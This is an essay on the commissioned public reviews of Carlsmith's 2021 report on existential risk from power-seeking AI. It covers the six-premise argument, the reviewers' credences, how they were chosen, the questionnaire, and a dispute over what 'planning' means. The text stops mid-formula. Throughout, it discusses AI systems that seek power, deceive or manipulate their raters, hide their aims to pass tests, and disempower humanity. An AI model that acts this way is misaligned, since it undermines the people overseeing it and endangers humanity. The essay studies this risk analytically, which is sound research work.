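# Commissioned public reviews of AI risk reports as an alternative to journal peer review

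## What did the 2021 report argue, and how was it reviewed?

A commissioned public review is a review that a report's author or funder requests and then publishes, with no journal deciding whether the report appears. In 2021 the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy used such reviews for *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report by one of its analysts, Joseph Carlsmith. The report examines the case for thinking that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could permanently take power from humanity. Funders often ask outsiders to comment on a draft, but the comments usually stay private. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains most of the reviews, usually with the reviewers' names, along with Carlsmith's replies and a table of everyone's probabilities. Carlsmith had estimated about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, and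 the reviewers' estimates ranged from roughly one in five million to more than 77%.

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion and has funded work on AI safety since 2015. Its staff choose causes by asking how much is at stake, how little others already spend on the problem, and how much further progress a grant could make possible. Blood tests help them judge the stakes for lead poisoning, but there is no comparable measurement for a catastrophe that has never happened, so a funder has to judge the stakes from an argument and how probable it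 finds each part.

Carlsmith wrote the report as part of Worldview Investigations, an Open Philanthropy project. He announced it in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2021) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, and presented it there as his personal view, not the institution's. In the comments, he described his aim as modest. He wanted to state and assess an argument that he and others took seriously and that people were already devoting a lot of resources to. He did not address what anyone could do to lower the risk or how such work would compare with other causes, which a grantmaker would also need to know.

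### The argument in six premises

Carlsmith starts by arguing that humans have reshaped the planet because they can plan, learn and cooperate better than other species, and that building agents that do these things much better than humans is "playing with fire". He then narrows this worry to power. Money, computing resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would have reason to seek power as a means. This claim is called instrumental convergence. *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, from a talk Carlsmith gave at Harvard in March 2022, contrasts the danger with ordinary accidents. A crashed plane stays where it is, and nuclear contamination spreads without trying to spread or to stop anyone from cleaning it up. An AI system that wanted power would work against the people trying to contain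 it.

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system has three properties:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when performed at an advanced level, such as scientific research, engineering, military or business strategy, or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
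- Strategic awareness: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment.

The definition of an APS system includes advanced capability because a weak system would do little harm if it went wrong, but the system need not outperform humans at everything. The other two properties are included because a system has an instrumental reason to seek power only if it makes plans and understands how power would help it.

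Another important term is "practically PS-aligned" (PS stands for "power-seeking"), which describes a system that does not seek power in unintended ways on any input it actually receives. Behaviour is "unintended" here if it comes from a problem with the system's objectives rather than from incompetence. In the Harvard talk, Carlsmith gives the example of an employee, for whom giving a bad presentation is a failure of competence and cleverly stealing the firm's money is a failure of alignment. The standard is weaker than perfect trustworthiness, because a system that would grab power in some bizarre situation still meets it if that situation never arises. Carlsmith told forum readers that he had earlier pictured the problem as finding objectives that would stay safe at almost any level of capability. The practical standard leaves more room for other methods, such as limiting what a system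 can do, how far ahead its goals reach, or which options it has.

Carlsmith assigned each premise a credence, which is a person's subjective probability that a claim is true. All but the first are conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one thing assuming another holds. This is usually written P(B | A) and read "the probability of B given A". The probability that A and B both happen is P(A) × P(B | A). For example, if APS systems become feasible in 65 of 100 imagined futures, and strong incentives to build them exist in 80% of those 65, then 52 futures have both. Repeating this step for the remaining premises gives the probability that every premise is true.

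| By 2070 | Credence, if the earlier premises hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that are practically PS-aligned than to build ones that are not but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
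| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. The 40% for premise 5 is his probability that AI systems will disempower humanity if they have already done a trillion dollars of damage. His probability of reaching disempowerment through all five steps is 5.4%.

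He supports some of the six numbers much more than others. He offers hardly any support for the first, which is his own forecast based on other Open Philanthropy research and expert opinion, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. He gives 80% for incentives mostly because APS systems would be useful, since running a company or acting as a personal assistant seems to require planning and a good understanding of the world. He uses "incentive" broadly. If people will buy tables, and the only tables anyone can build are flammable, there is an incentive to build flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer safe ones. The remaining 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialised tools, none of them an APS system, do the work well enough.

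Premise 3 gets the longest discussion. Carlsmith saw two general obstacles to giving a system the right objectives. First, developers often have to train on a stand-in for what they want, such as a human rater's approval, and a capable enough system might earn approval by deceiving or manipulating the rater. Second, even a good criterion can produce a system that pursues something else. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans want food, sex and status, and they use condoms to avoid having children. Carlsmith still gave the premise only a 40% probability, because it compares two difficulties and he was unsure of both. Training hard against visible power-seeking might prevent much of the problem, and ordinary testing might expose many bad systems before anyone deployed them. A system could hide its aims to pass the tests, but he regarded that as a fairly specific behaviour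 that developers would be looking for.

Premise 4 sets a threshold of $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He expected quite a few warning shots first, meaning early, survivable AI failures that alert people to a larger danger, so the premise holds only if people respond badly to them. He still went as high as 65% because many developers were likely to be involved, some would be less cautious than others, and the careful ones would be under pressure to keep pace with the careless ones. Premise 5 is that the harm then grows from that threshold to the end of human control. He thought the world might well respond effectively once damage reached $1 trillion, but he was far from certain.

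A reader could reject premise 6. Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. Someone who expected the AI systems to build a good future on their own might not count the loss of human power as a catastrophe. One argument for such optimism is that intelligent minds will all converge on what is objectively right. Carlsmith found this argument weak, and he also admitted that he had not thought much about premise 6.

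### How firmly Carlsmith held the number

Joe Carlsmith was not very confident in the numbers in his 2021 report. He wrote that readers should hold them "very lightly" and that he had not worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He told forum readers that putting low and high values into all the premises gave results from about 0.1% to about 40%. He thought his estimate might be too high because the report described one very specific way for the future to go, and because he had discussed it mostly with friends and colleagues who already worried about it. He also thought it might be too low, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong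 incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

As a partial check, he compressed the argument into three premises, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, close to the original figure. He did not think this proved much, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

Within two days of the announcement, a forum reader named Rob Bensinger objected to the total. Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group with a notably pessimistic view of AI risk, pointed out that 5% for catastrophe means 95% confidence that there will be none, which he found far too confident. He considered a probability of 5% no more modest than one of 95%. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom Carlsmith had consulted on earlier drafts, disagreed. Christiano wrote that most events this specific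 never happen, so 5% and 95% are not equally plausible starting points, and the probability has to come from the strength of the argument. That seems right about the starting point, but it does not settle whether 5% is the right final estimate. Carlsmith said that the figure could be too low and that at times it seemed to him too high.

Carlsmith gave numbers because he thought a phrase like "significant risk" gives other people too little to disagree with. Two readers may both accept the phrase while one means 2% and the other 60%. When every premise has a credence, a critic can point to the step where the disagreement starts and say how large it is. This also made the report easy to review in an unusual way, since reviewers could give their own credences for the same six premises.

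### Why not a journal?

In journal peer review, an editor first decides whether a manuscript should be reviewed, then sends it to specialists, often two or three. These referees are usually unpaid and anonymous to the author. They write reports on whether the work is sound, new and important enough for the journal. The editor weighs the reports and accepts the manuscript, asks for revisions or rejects it. The author sees the reports, but in most cases readers learn only that the article was accepted.

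Carlsmith's report is poorly suited to journal peer review. Its main text is about fifty pages, longer than most journals accept. It also covers machine learning, commercial competition, international coordination and moral philosophy, and few referees could judge all four. The credences are a harder problem, because a referee can't check the 40% on premise 3 the way they could check a proof or a statistical analysis. They can criticize the reasoning behind it, as philosophy referees often do, but beyond that they can only give a different number. A funder would most like to know that number, but a decision to accept or reject the paper doesn't include it.

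Carlsmith still published the argument academically. He later cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection, as he explained in *Shorter version of report on existential risk*. One of the book's three editors, the philosopher David Thorstad, had reviewed the original for Open Philanthropy and had given a lower probability than any other reviewer.

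Carlsmith published the report and its reviews in stages over two and a half years. He made the draft public in April 2021, as an online document with an open request for feedback, and posted the first ten reviews on 16 December 2021. In May 2022 he added a note to the report saying that his own estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he left the original six credences unchanged, so the calculation in the text still ends at 5%. The report went onto arXiv, a public server for research papers that does not require peer review, in June 2022. Carlsmith later added to the post containing the reviews, with one by the forecaster Eli Lifland in October 2022, one by the philosopher Ben Levinstein in July 2023, and the forecasts and comments of 21 superforecasters in October 2023. Superforecasters are people with strong measured records of forecasting accuracy, and the company Good Judgment recruited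 these 21 with funding from Open Philanthropy.

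## Who reviewed the report, and how were they chosen?

Twelve reviews of the report are public, ten of them signed and two anonymous. Carlsmith listed the named reviewers without saying where they worked and described the two anonymous reviewers only by occupation.

| Reviewer | Position around the time of the review |
|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Recent economics graduate of Columbia University |
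| Ben Garfinkel | AI governance researcher, Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Researcher, Center on Long-Term Risk |
| Ben Levinstein | Philosopher, University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign |
| Eli Lifland | Forecaster with the group Samotsvety |
| Neel Nanda | AI safety researcher at the start of his career |
| Nate Soares | Executive director, Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
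| Christian Tarsney | Philosopher, Global Priorities Institute, Oxford |
| David Thorstad | Philosopher, Global Priorities Institute, Oxford |
| David Wallace | Philosopher of physics, University of Pittsburgh |
| Anonymous 1 | Software engineer in an AI research team |
| Anonymous 2 | Academic computer scientist |

Four of the twelve reviewers are academic philosophers, and Carlsmith also trained as a philosopher. Another four (Garfinkel, Kokotajlo, Nanda and Soares) were already working on risks from AI. The Future of Humanity Institute studied threats to humanity's survival, and the Center on Long-Term Risk works on preventing suffering on a very large scale. Philosophers and economists at the Global Priorities Institute studied how to do the most good with limited resources. According to his CV, Thorstad was there from July 2020 until August 2023, when he moved to Vanderbilt University.

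An academic economist who worked on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public "in this format". Carlsmith did not explain what the economist disliked about the format. Two other reviewers are anonymous, so the economist could presumably have published anonymously but still declined. This gap is unfortunate because premise 2 and much of premise 4 are about economics, specifically what firms would gain from APS systems and whether competition would push careful developers to copy careless ones. Among the published reviewers, Aschenbrenner was the closest to an economist, and he had just finished his first degree.

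### How people got onto the list

A reader told Carlsmith that the reviewers were all individually great but somewhat surprising as a group, and asked what he had been aiming for. Carlsmith replied that they had become reviewers in different ways. Open Philanthropy approached a few because it expected them to have well-developed views that disagreed with the report, some more pessimistic and some more optimistic, and it wanted to understand their best objections. It approached a few others because it wanted to see how generally thoughtful people with different backgrounds would react. A few responded to a note telling the Global Priorities Institute that its staff were welcome to send reviews, and a few came by "other miscellaneous routes".

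He did not say which reviewers came by which route, though some are easy to guess. Soares ran an institute known for its pessimism. Garfinkel had publicly criticised the usual arguments for AI risk, and the report cites his criticism among the objections it tries to take into account. Thorstad and Tarsney worked at the institute that received the note. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, called himself "less steeped in the AI debate", so Open Philanthropy may have asked him for a fresh reaction. These guesses are not enough to sort the reviews into groups.

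Carlsmith also did not say how many people Open Philanthropy approached or how many refused. If twenty prominent sceptics had declined because they thought the topic was silly, the published reviews would look exactly as they do now. The note to the Global Priorities Institute raises the same problem, since only people interested enough to read a long report about AI would have answered it. It is also unclear who made the final choice of reviewers. Carlsmith wrote about what "we" wanted, which leaves open how far he picked his own reviewers. At a journal, the author may be asked to suggest referees, but the editor chooses them.

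Lifland and Levinstein joined later, and Carlsmith gave the dates but didn't explain why they were added. Lifland posted his review on two discussion sites on 30 September 2022, and Carlsmith added it to the collection two weeks later. This suggests that Lifland may have written it on his own initiative, but neither man's account makes this certain. Levinstein's review appeared in July 2023, and how it came about is undocumented.

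When the late reviewers wrote, the first ten reviews were already online and Carlsmith had raised his own estimate. Lifland noted that one of his own complaints resembled an objection in Soares's review. AI had also changed. Aschenbrenner warned that his answers, dated August 2021, gave his views as of about July of that year, while Levinstein's review came out more than seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. If Levinstein was more worried than Aschenbrenner about some premise, part of the difference could come from what each had seen AI systems do.

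### The missing machine-learning researchers

The reader who found the list of reviewers surprising was thinking particularly of the lack of mainstream researchers from machine learning, the field that builds the systems in question. Carlsmith answered that he would be interested in more reviews from such people, but that understanding their reactions in particular "wasn't our priority here".

This is a reasonable answer if the aim was to find good objections, since a philosopher can spot a bad inference as well as an engineer can. It is less satisfying for premises 1 and 3, which concern what developers will be able to build and how hard it will be to make it safe. For example, an APS system has to plan, but Garfinkel and Carlsmith discovered in the comments under the reviews that they meant different things by planning. Garfinkel's test case was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the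 board game Go. AlphaGo normally searches through possible continuations of the game before it picks a move. Without the search, its neural network (the trained part of the program) turns a board position straight into a move, and more time would not improve the choice. Garfinkel thought that only the version with the search was clearly planning. Carlsmith used a looser definition, on which a network plans if something like a simulation happens inside it and helps determine the output.

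Garfinkel doubted that a network with few layers could do much of this. Another reader then objected that developers can train a network without search to reproduce much of what search achieves, with an efficient use of computing. This technical question has been studied experimentally, and it affects which systems the whole argument applies to. It came up because a reader happened to join the discussion. A reviewer who trained such networks professionally might have raised it earlier, and might also have said whether anyone in the field would draw the line where either man did.

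Some machine-learning researchers had seen the work before the reviewers did. Carlsmith thanks 22 people for input on earlier stages of the project, including Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, known for research on how language models improve as they grow, and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley. Their comments are private, so readers cannot tell whether they accepted the premises. All three were also interested in AI safety, so they poorly represent colleagues who had never thought much about the subject.

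Carlsmith posted a request for feedback on the draft to the Effective Altruism Forum. Anyone could respond, but a machine-learning researcher with no connection to effective altruism would have had little reason to look there.

### Ties to the author and the funder

Garfinkel and Soares are among the 22 people named in the acknowledgements, so at least two reviewers had helped with the report before they reviewed it. Carlsmith also credits Garfinkel in his notes for discussions about what "intelligence" should mean. In his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel wrote that the discussion of why people might use AI systems they knew to be misaligned changed his mind most. He added that other parts would probably have influenced him more if he had not already come across many of the points in earlier drafts or in conversation with Carlsmith.

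Garfinkel and Soares had earlier contact with Carlsmith but still disagreed with him. Garfinkel remained more optimistic than Carlsmith and found the section on instrumental convergence the least convincing, while Soares gave the highest estimate of all the reviewers. Their reviews can't show how the report reads to someone new to it, because Carlsmith had been able to answer their earlier objections in the draft, and Garfinkel already knew what Carlsmith meant by passages that might have puzzled a stranger.

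At least four of the twelve reviewers (Soares, Garfinkel, Tarsney and Thorstad) worked for organisations that had received grants from the funder, Open Philanthropy: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute. Carlsmith's post has no statement of reviewers' interests, and outsiders cannot check the ties of the two anonymous reviewers.

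It is hard to say which way these ties would bias a reviewer. A researcher might hesitate to embarrass a funder by harshly criticizing its analyst's report. But an institute that works on AI risk can raise money more easily if donors think the risk is high, which would give Soares a reason to argue that Carlsmith's number was too low. Thorstad's institute also depended partly on Open Philanthropy, yet he disagreed sharply with the report and gave the lowest estimate of all. I worry more about the people who never produced a review, because nobody can inspect their reasoning.

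Carlsmith also had personal links to Oxford. His CV lists a doctoral scholarship from the Future of Humanity Institute, and his supervisor, Hilary Greaves, was the founding director of the Global Priorities Institute. Three of the reviewers worked at these two institutes. Such links are hard to avoid in a small field, and referees for specialist journals often know the people they are judging. Still, the note to the Global Priorities Institute was an invitation to a group close to him, even though it brought in some of his harshest critics.

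Reviewers sent their reviews to "Nick" at an Open Philanthropy address, evidently Nick Beckstead, whom Carlsmith thanks for guiding the investigation throughout. They could also send him remarks they did not want Carlsmith to see. He was something like an editor, except that he had helped supervise the work under review. Reviewers could also email or call Carlsmith with questions while reading, which must have prevented some misunderstandings and may have softened some complaints.

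There is no mention of payment in the instructions or in Carlsmith's post, so it is unclear whether the reviewers were paid. Paying them would not necessarily be bad, because reading the report and answering a long questionnaire takes many hours, and without pay the people most likely to do it are those who already care about the subject.

The draft was already public, so friendly reviewers could offer only praise, which counts against the suspicion that Open Philanthropy wanted lenient reviews. The reviewers also had no way to insist on changes. Thorstad later recalled that Open Philanthropy had commissioned academic reviews of several of its better-known reports, that not all of the reviews were enthusiastic, and that they did not always lead to action.

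### What the choice of reviewers allows a reader to conclude

Choosing reviewers because they disagree is a good way to find objections. If Soares thinks 5% is far too low and Garfinkel thinks it is too high, each can point to the premise they think Carlsmith got wrong, and a funder can then investigate it. Newcomers can raise objections that someone who had spent years among AI safety researchers might have stopped raising, and the value of those objections does not depend on how many experts share them. Aschenbrenner, for example, argued that rival powers usually keep each other in check, as other countries do with China, and asked why the same would not happen with AI systems.

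It would be a mistake, though, to average the reviewers' numbers and call the result expert opinion. Suppose, with invented figures, that experts belong to two camps. Optimists put the risk at 1% and pessimists at 50%. If *w* is the pessimists' share of the field, the average expert estimate is

*w* × 50% + (1 − *w*) × 1%.

This comes to 5.9% when pessimists make up a tenth of the field and 25.5% when they make up half. A funder that invites five people from each camp will get an average of 25.5% in both cases, because inviting equal numbers sets *w* to one half. The reviews help with the other two numbers in the formula and the reasons for them, but they contain no information about *w*. The median also depends on whom the funder invited.

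The range of views may also be too narrow. Thorstad gave a low estimate, but he has written that almost all readers of his academic papers are substantially less confident than he is in many of the effective altruist claims he criticises. He was not speaking only of AI, so this does not establish that a typical philosopher would give an even lower number. But it suggests that some people dismiss the argument more completely than he does, and they are unlikely to volunteer to read it closely.

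To learn the balance of opinion, one would have to survey a group chosen in advance, such as everyone who published at a particular machine-learning conference, or a random sample of that group. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, cites several such surveys and acknowledges that many leading AI researchers express sympathy in them for claims of existential risk. Surveys also suffer when people don't reply, but the organisers can report how many they asked. The weakness of surveys is that respondents give quick answers to short questions, so a low estimate might come from someone with a strong objection to premise 3 or from someone who has never heard of instrumental convergence.

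## What were the reviewers asked, and what was published?

Most reviewers filled in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a questionnaire with twenty questions under headings that follow the sections of Carlsmith's draft. Open Philanthropy told reviewers that short answers were fine.

| Part of the form | Questions | What the reviewer had to give |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1–3 | Whether the project's framing makes sense; a brief summary of the argument; whether the report is clear, reasonable and convincing |
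| Timelines | 4–5 | Objections to the idea of an APS system; probability of premise 1 |
| Incentives | 6–7 | Whether the reasons are persuasive; probability of premise 2 |
| Alignment | 8 | Whether the discussion is persuasive |
| Deployment | 9–10 | Whether the discussion is persuasive; probability of premise 3 |
| Correction | 11–13 | Whether the discussion is persuasive; probabilities of premises 4 and 5 |
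| Catastrophe | 14–15 | Comments; probability of premise 6 |
| Overall probabilities | 16–18 | Comments on Carlsmith's six numbers; the reviewer's own total; final comments |
| Permissions | 19–20 | Whether Open Philanthropy may publish the answers, and the reviewer's name |

The alignment part has no separate probability because premise 3 compares safe systems with unsafe ones that people would still want to deploy. The probability therefore comes after the questions about deployment.

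The summary in question 2 is a way to check whether the reviewer understood the report. Without that check, a referee who has misunderstood a paper can write pages of criticism before anyone notices. In his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel split the argument into stages, listed Carlsmith's main reasons for each, and deliberately changed some of the terms so that any divergence from Carlsmith's meaning would be easier to see. Carlsmith replied that the summary was basically what he had meant, except that Garfinkel described planning as running internal simulations, which was more specific than he had in mind.

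Aschenbrenner skipped the summary and wrote only that the argument was clear. A summary would have helped with his objection that rivals would keep AI systems in check unless one system suddenly leapt ahead of the rest or many of them deceived people together for years. Carlsmith answered that he was assuming neither. He pointed out that humans compete with each other all the time and no single human has taken over the world, but chimpanzees have still lost power to humans as a whole. Aschenbrenner knew that the report claimed to make a more general case, so he may have understood it and disagreed. A few sentences from him on how people could lose out to many competing systems would have shown whether he understood it.

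Under question 3, Garfinkel praised the report's clarity but found "permanent disempowerment" fuzzy. He asked whether humanity would count as disempowered in the world of *The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Robin Hanson in which computer emulations of human minds dominate. Carlsmith thought it depended on whether the emulations were human and, if they weren't, on how far people had intended the change. He considered it an edge case for his definition if people had traded their power away through a series of voluntary deals without wanting the overall result. The ambiguity matters because reviewers had to estimate the probability of permanent disempowerment a few pages later.

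### Why ask for a number as well as an opinion?

A reviewer's written comments and probabilities can give different impressions of how much the reviewer disagrees with Carlsmith. On incentives, Garfinkel rejected one of Carlsmith's reasons, that planning makes a system more useful. He thought a system without planning could in principle learn to do anything a planner can do, given enough experience. He still gave 80%, the same as Carlsmith, because he expected planning to be the most efficient route with the techniques available. On correction, he called the discussion "reasonably persuasive" but gave both premises lower probabilities than Carlsmith did, 50% against 65% and 30% against 40%. Someone who read only his comments would probably have guessed that he disagreed more about incentives.

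A reviewer can also give the same probability as the report's author but disagree about what it covers. Aschenbrenner adopted Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 but said that nearly all of it covered systems that were only "subtly misaligned", such as an AI that maximised GDP and neglected opera. Carlsmith was mostly worried about systems whose aims had nothing to do with what people care about, and he doubted that maximising GDP would turn out well either.

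Question 17 let reviewers judge the overall risk directly. Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner both gave the product of their six earlier answers, so their responses to this question added no separate estimate to compare with that product.

### A probability as a choice between lotteries

Open Philanthropy told reviewers that the claims were imprecisely worded and that it wanted only rough probabilities, which it preferred to words like "plausible". A footnote explains one way to define such a probability. Someone who would rather be offered $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on 1 than $10,000 if Kanye West becomes the next president thinks West has less than a 10% chance.

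More generally, let *p* be a person's credence in a claim, *q* the known chance of winning on the die, and *u* the value of the prize. The bet on the claim is worth *p* × *u* and the bet on the die *q* × *u*, so the person should take the bet on the claim if *p* is greater than *q*. The value of the prize cancels out, so it doesn't matter how much the person cares about money. Changing *q* until the person has no preference between the bets reveals *p*. For a conditional probability, such as that of premise 2, both bets have to be called off if the earlier premise turns out false.

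The lottery works badly for premises 5 and 6. A prize of $10,000 is worth very little to someone in a world where AI systems have permanently taken power, so *u* no longer cancels. A person could think disempowerment very likely and still sensibly choose the die. The footnote describes the lottery as only "one way" of defining a probability and refers readers elsewhere for the complications. For the later premises, the lottery is best read as an illustration of what a credence is. Aschenbrenner put question marks after his figures for premises 5 and 6, "20%?" and "50%?".

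### Private remarks and permission to publish

By default, Open Philanthropy shared each reviewer's answers with Carlsmith so that he could improve the next version. The private channel to Nick Beckstead resembles the confidential comments that some journals let referees send to the editor. A reviewer could use it to say, for example, that the author seems out of his depth on some topic, which is awkward to write where the author will read it. But nobody outside Open Philanthropy can tell whether Beckstead received any such remarks, or whether they were harsher than the published reviews. Reviewers could also write comments on their own copy of the draft, but Carlsmith's list of reviews doesn't include these copies.

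Open Philanthropy ended by asking whether it could publish the answers and then whether it could add the reviewer's name. It preferred names because it thought they gave readers useful context, but it accepted anonymity. Reviewers could therefore finish and reread their reviews before deciding. But a reviewer who read these questions before starting would have known that publication was likely and might have written more cautiously. Researchers have looked for this effect in trials of signed reviewing.

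A drawback of letting reviewers decide afterwards is that they can withhold a review for any reason, including that it is unusually damaging or embarrassing. Carlsmith at least disclosed that the economist's review was missing. The permission questions also covered only the reviewer's own answers, with no mention that Carlsmith would add replies.

### What readers received

The table in Carlsmith's post lists each reviewer's probabilities and main objections. For example, it shows Garfinkel's 15% for premise 3, and his full published review gives several pages of reasons, with Carlsmith's answers in blue between the paragraphs.

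Open Philanthropy seems to have edited the reviews very little. At one point Garfinkel contrasts behaviour produced "by planning processes" with behaviour produced "through planning processes", which mean the same thing. Carlsmith asks underneath whether a "not" is missing, and the published version includes both the sentence and his question.

A more serious misunderstanding also remained in the published review. Carlsmith had used human evolution as a warning, because selection for passing on genes produced people who want other things. Garfinkel found this fairly reassuring. He argued that if evolution had given people a single-minded drive to spread their genes, AI developers might also have little control over what their systems wanted. Carlsmith replied that he didn't think he had understood the point. He would have found such a drive comforting, because it would suggest that systems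 end up wanting whatever people select them for. Garfinkel's review contains no further answer. A second round of refereeing might have cleared this up, but readers of most journals would never have learned of the confusion.

Carlsmith conceded a good deal in some of his inserted replies. Garfinkel suggested that danger might come more from how people connect many AI models than from how they train each one. Carlsmith called this important and said that people working on alignment tended to picture a single training process. He was blunter when Aschenbrenner imagined someone suddenly building an advanced system in a garage, saying this felt like a "straw man".

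The arrangement favours the author. Carlsmith's first reply to Aschenbrenner is about twice as long as the objection it answers, and it comes before Aschenbrenner has finished his case. Aschenbrenner doesn't get to respond in the document. Readers can at least judge the reply, which they can't do when an author answers referees in a private letter to an editor.

### Soares's free-form comments

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares gave probabilities for the three-premise version of the argument instead of for all six premises. Carlsmith had included the shorter version in an appendix, partly because of worries about splitting a claim into many steps. Soares gave 85% to APS systems becoming feasible by 2070, 95% to safe ones being much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and 95% to the unsafe ones causing an existential catastrophe. The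 product is about 77%.

Soares's third number covers several steps that other reviewers judged separately. For example, he gave no separate probability for $1 trillion of damage, or for that damage growing into the end of human control. His first number isn't quite comparable either. He said that the systems he worried about didn't fit the definition of an APS system neatly, so he would instead consider systems able to think deeply enough to create things like lethal nanomachines. He warned that this difference might explain some of his apparent disagreement with Carlsmith.

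The free format gave Soares room for background views that no question on the form covered. He expected the people in charge of dangerous AI to blunder, as in *Catch-22*, and he thought this could be fatal even if alignment was only moderately hard. The format also let Carlsmith ask how much Soares's numbers would change if human-level AI arrived after 2070, and Soares answered that the odds would be much better. Soares hadn't wanted to tidy up his quick replies for publication, so Rob Bensinger summarised some of them in the text.

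### What did "planning" mean?

Garfinkel thought the report should say more about why planning was one of the three defining properties of an APS system. He based his own definition loosely on a textbook about reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward. A system's policy is the rule that determines what it does given what it observes. The policy can improve through real experience, or through a simulation that predicts how other policies would perform. Garfinkel used "planning" for cases where the simulation ran inside the system and changed its policy. AlphaGo plans in this sense when it searches through possible moves. Dactyl, a robot-hand system, practised with a Rubik's cube in a simulation outside the system, which counts as learning instead.

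On this view, planning doesn't make a system any more likely to seek power. A chess program can learn to protect its queen simply by playing enough games. A system that learned murder or world conquest by trial and error would alarm people with its early failures. But if it planned by rehearsing inside a simulation that nobody could read, its developers might notice nothing.

Garfinkel also couldn't see how a feedforward network with frozen weights could plan, however large it was. Such a network passes each input through its layers once and no longer learns. Carlsmith replied in the document that they seemed to be using different concepts of planning. He meant deciding what to do in a particular case, even if the overall policy stays the same. He thought a frozen network could model the results of several actions and choose one.

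After publication, Garfinkel commented that he and Carlsmith still hadn't understood each other. He pointed to Carlsmith's statement that a frozen feedforward network "could do whatever humans do" when planning a trip. Garfinkel said that if AlphaGo counted as planning both with and without its search, he no longer knew what the distinction was for. Another commenter, evidently Kokotajlo, suggested that a big enough network might learn to do something like a search internally, because that could be the simplest way to score well. Garfinkel doubted it. He thought an important mark of a planner was that it could reach a better decision by thinking for longer, without learning anything new.

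Carlsmith then named his own, looser idea "Joe-planning" and Garfinkel's "Ben-planning". In Ben-planning, the simulation leaves the system with a different and better policy. He proposed testing for this by giving the system a problem, letting it run its simulations and answer, then giving it the same problem again. With Ben-planning, the second answer can be better because of the first round of simulation, while Joe-planning doesn't require any improvement. He agreed that Ben-planning brought an extra danger, since a system could change its behaviour without any new data. But he thought a newly trained Joe-planner could also seek power if its simulations were better than those of earlier models and it found an advantage they had missed.

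This was progress, but Carlsmith's test for Ben-planning doesn't quite capture Garfinkel's idea. AlphaGo's search finds a better move when it has more time. But if it searches again from the same position without keeping its earlier results, there is no reason to expect it to play better the second time. AlphaGo would therefore fail the test, even though it was Garfinkel's main example of a planner. Carlsmith had ended his description of the test with a question mark, and Garfinkel didn't answer in that thread.

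Soares used the word in another way. He thought any AI that could design a device to do a specific job in the real world must already be planning, because it had to focus on what the device would do. Carlsmith was sympathetic but asked whether this kind of planning would lead a system to seek power. He pointed out that squirrels store nuts for the winter without taking other steps that might help them survive it, though he admitted he didn't know the science on squirrels. So the three men were not all judging the same thing when they gave a probability that APS systems would become feasible, and readers could not have seen this if the men had given only numbers.

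### Anchoring on Carlsmith's numbers

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift towards a number they have already seen. The reviewers had read the report, including its probabilities, before they filled in the form. The form also lists all six of Carlsmith's numbers, after the questions about the separate premises and just before the question about the reviewer's overall estimate.

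Aschenbrenner gave all six of his answers in relation to Carlsmith's. He called Carlsmith's 65% for premise 1 too high and gave 25%. He wrote that 80% for premise 2 seemed right. For premises 3 and 4 he wrote "I'll accept Joe's" figure, and for the last two he put Carlsmith's number in brackets beside his own. "I'll accept" could mean that he had no strong view on premises 3 and 4, whereas "seems right" sounds like a judgement. This matters because using Garfinkel's 15% and 50% for those two premises would have lowered his total from about 0.5% to 0.15%.

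A funder shouldn't count the 40% as a second, independent estimate, though accepting the number wasn't necessarily a mistake. Aschenbrenner was open about being new to the subject, and Carlsmith had spent far longer on it.

Anchoring would also make reviewers look closer together than they really are. As a simple model, suppose a reviewer would have said *b* without seeing the report, Carlsmith said *c*, and the reviewer moves a fraction *w* of the way towards him. The published number is

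*r* = (1 − *w*) × *b* + *w* × *c*.

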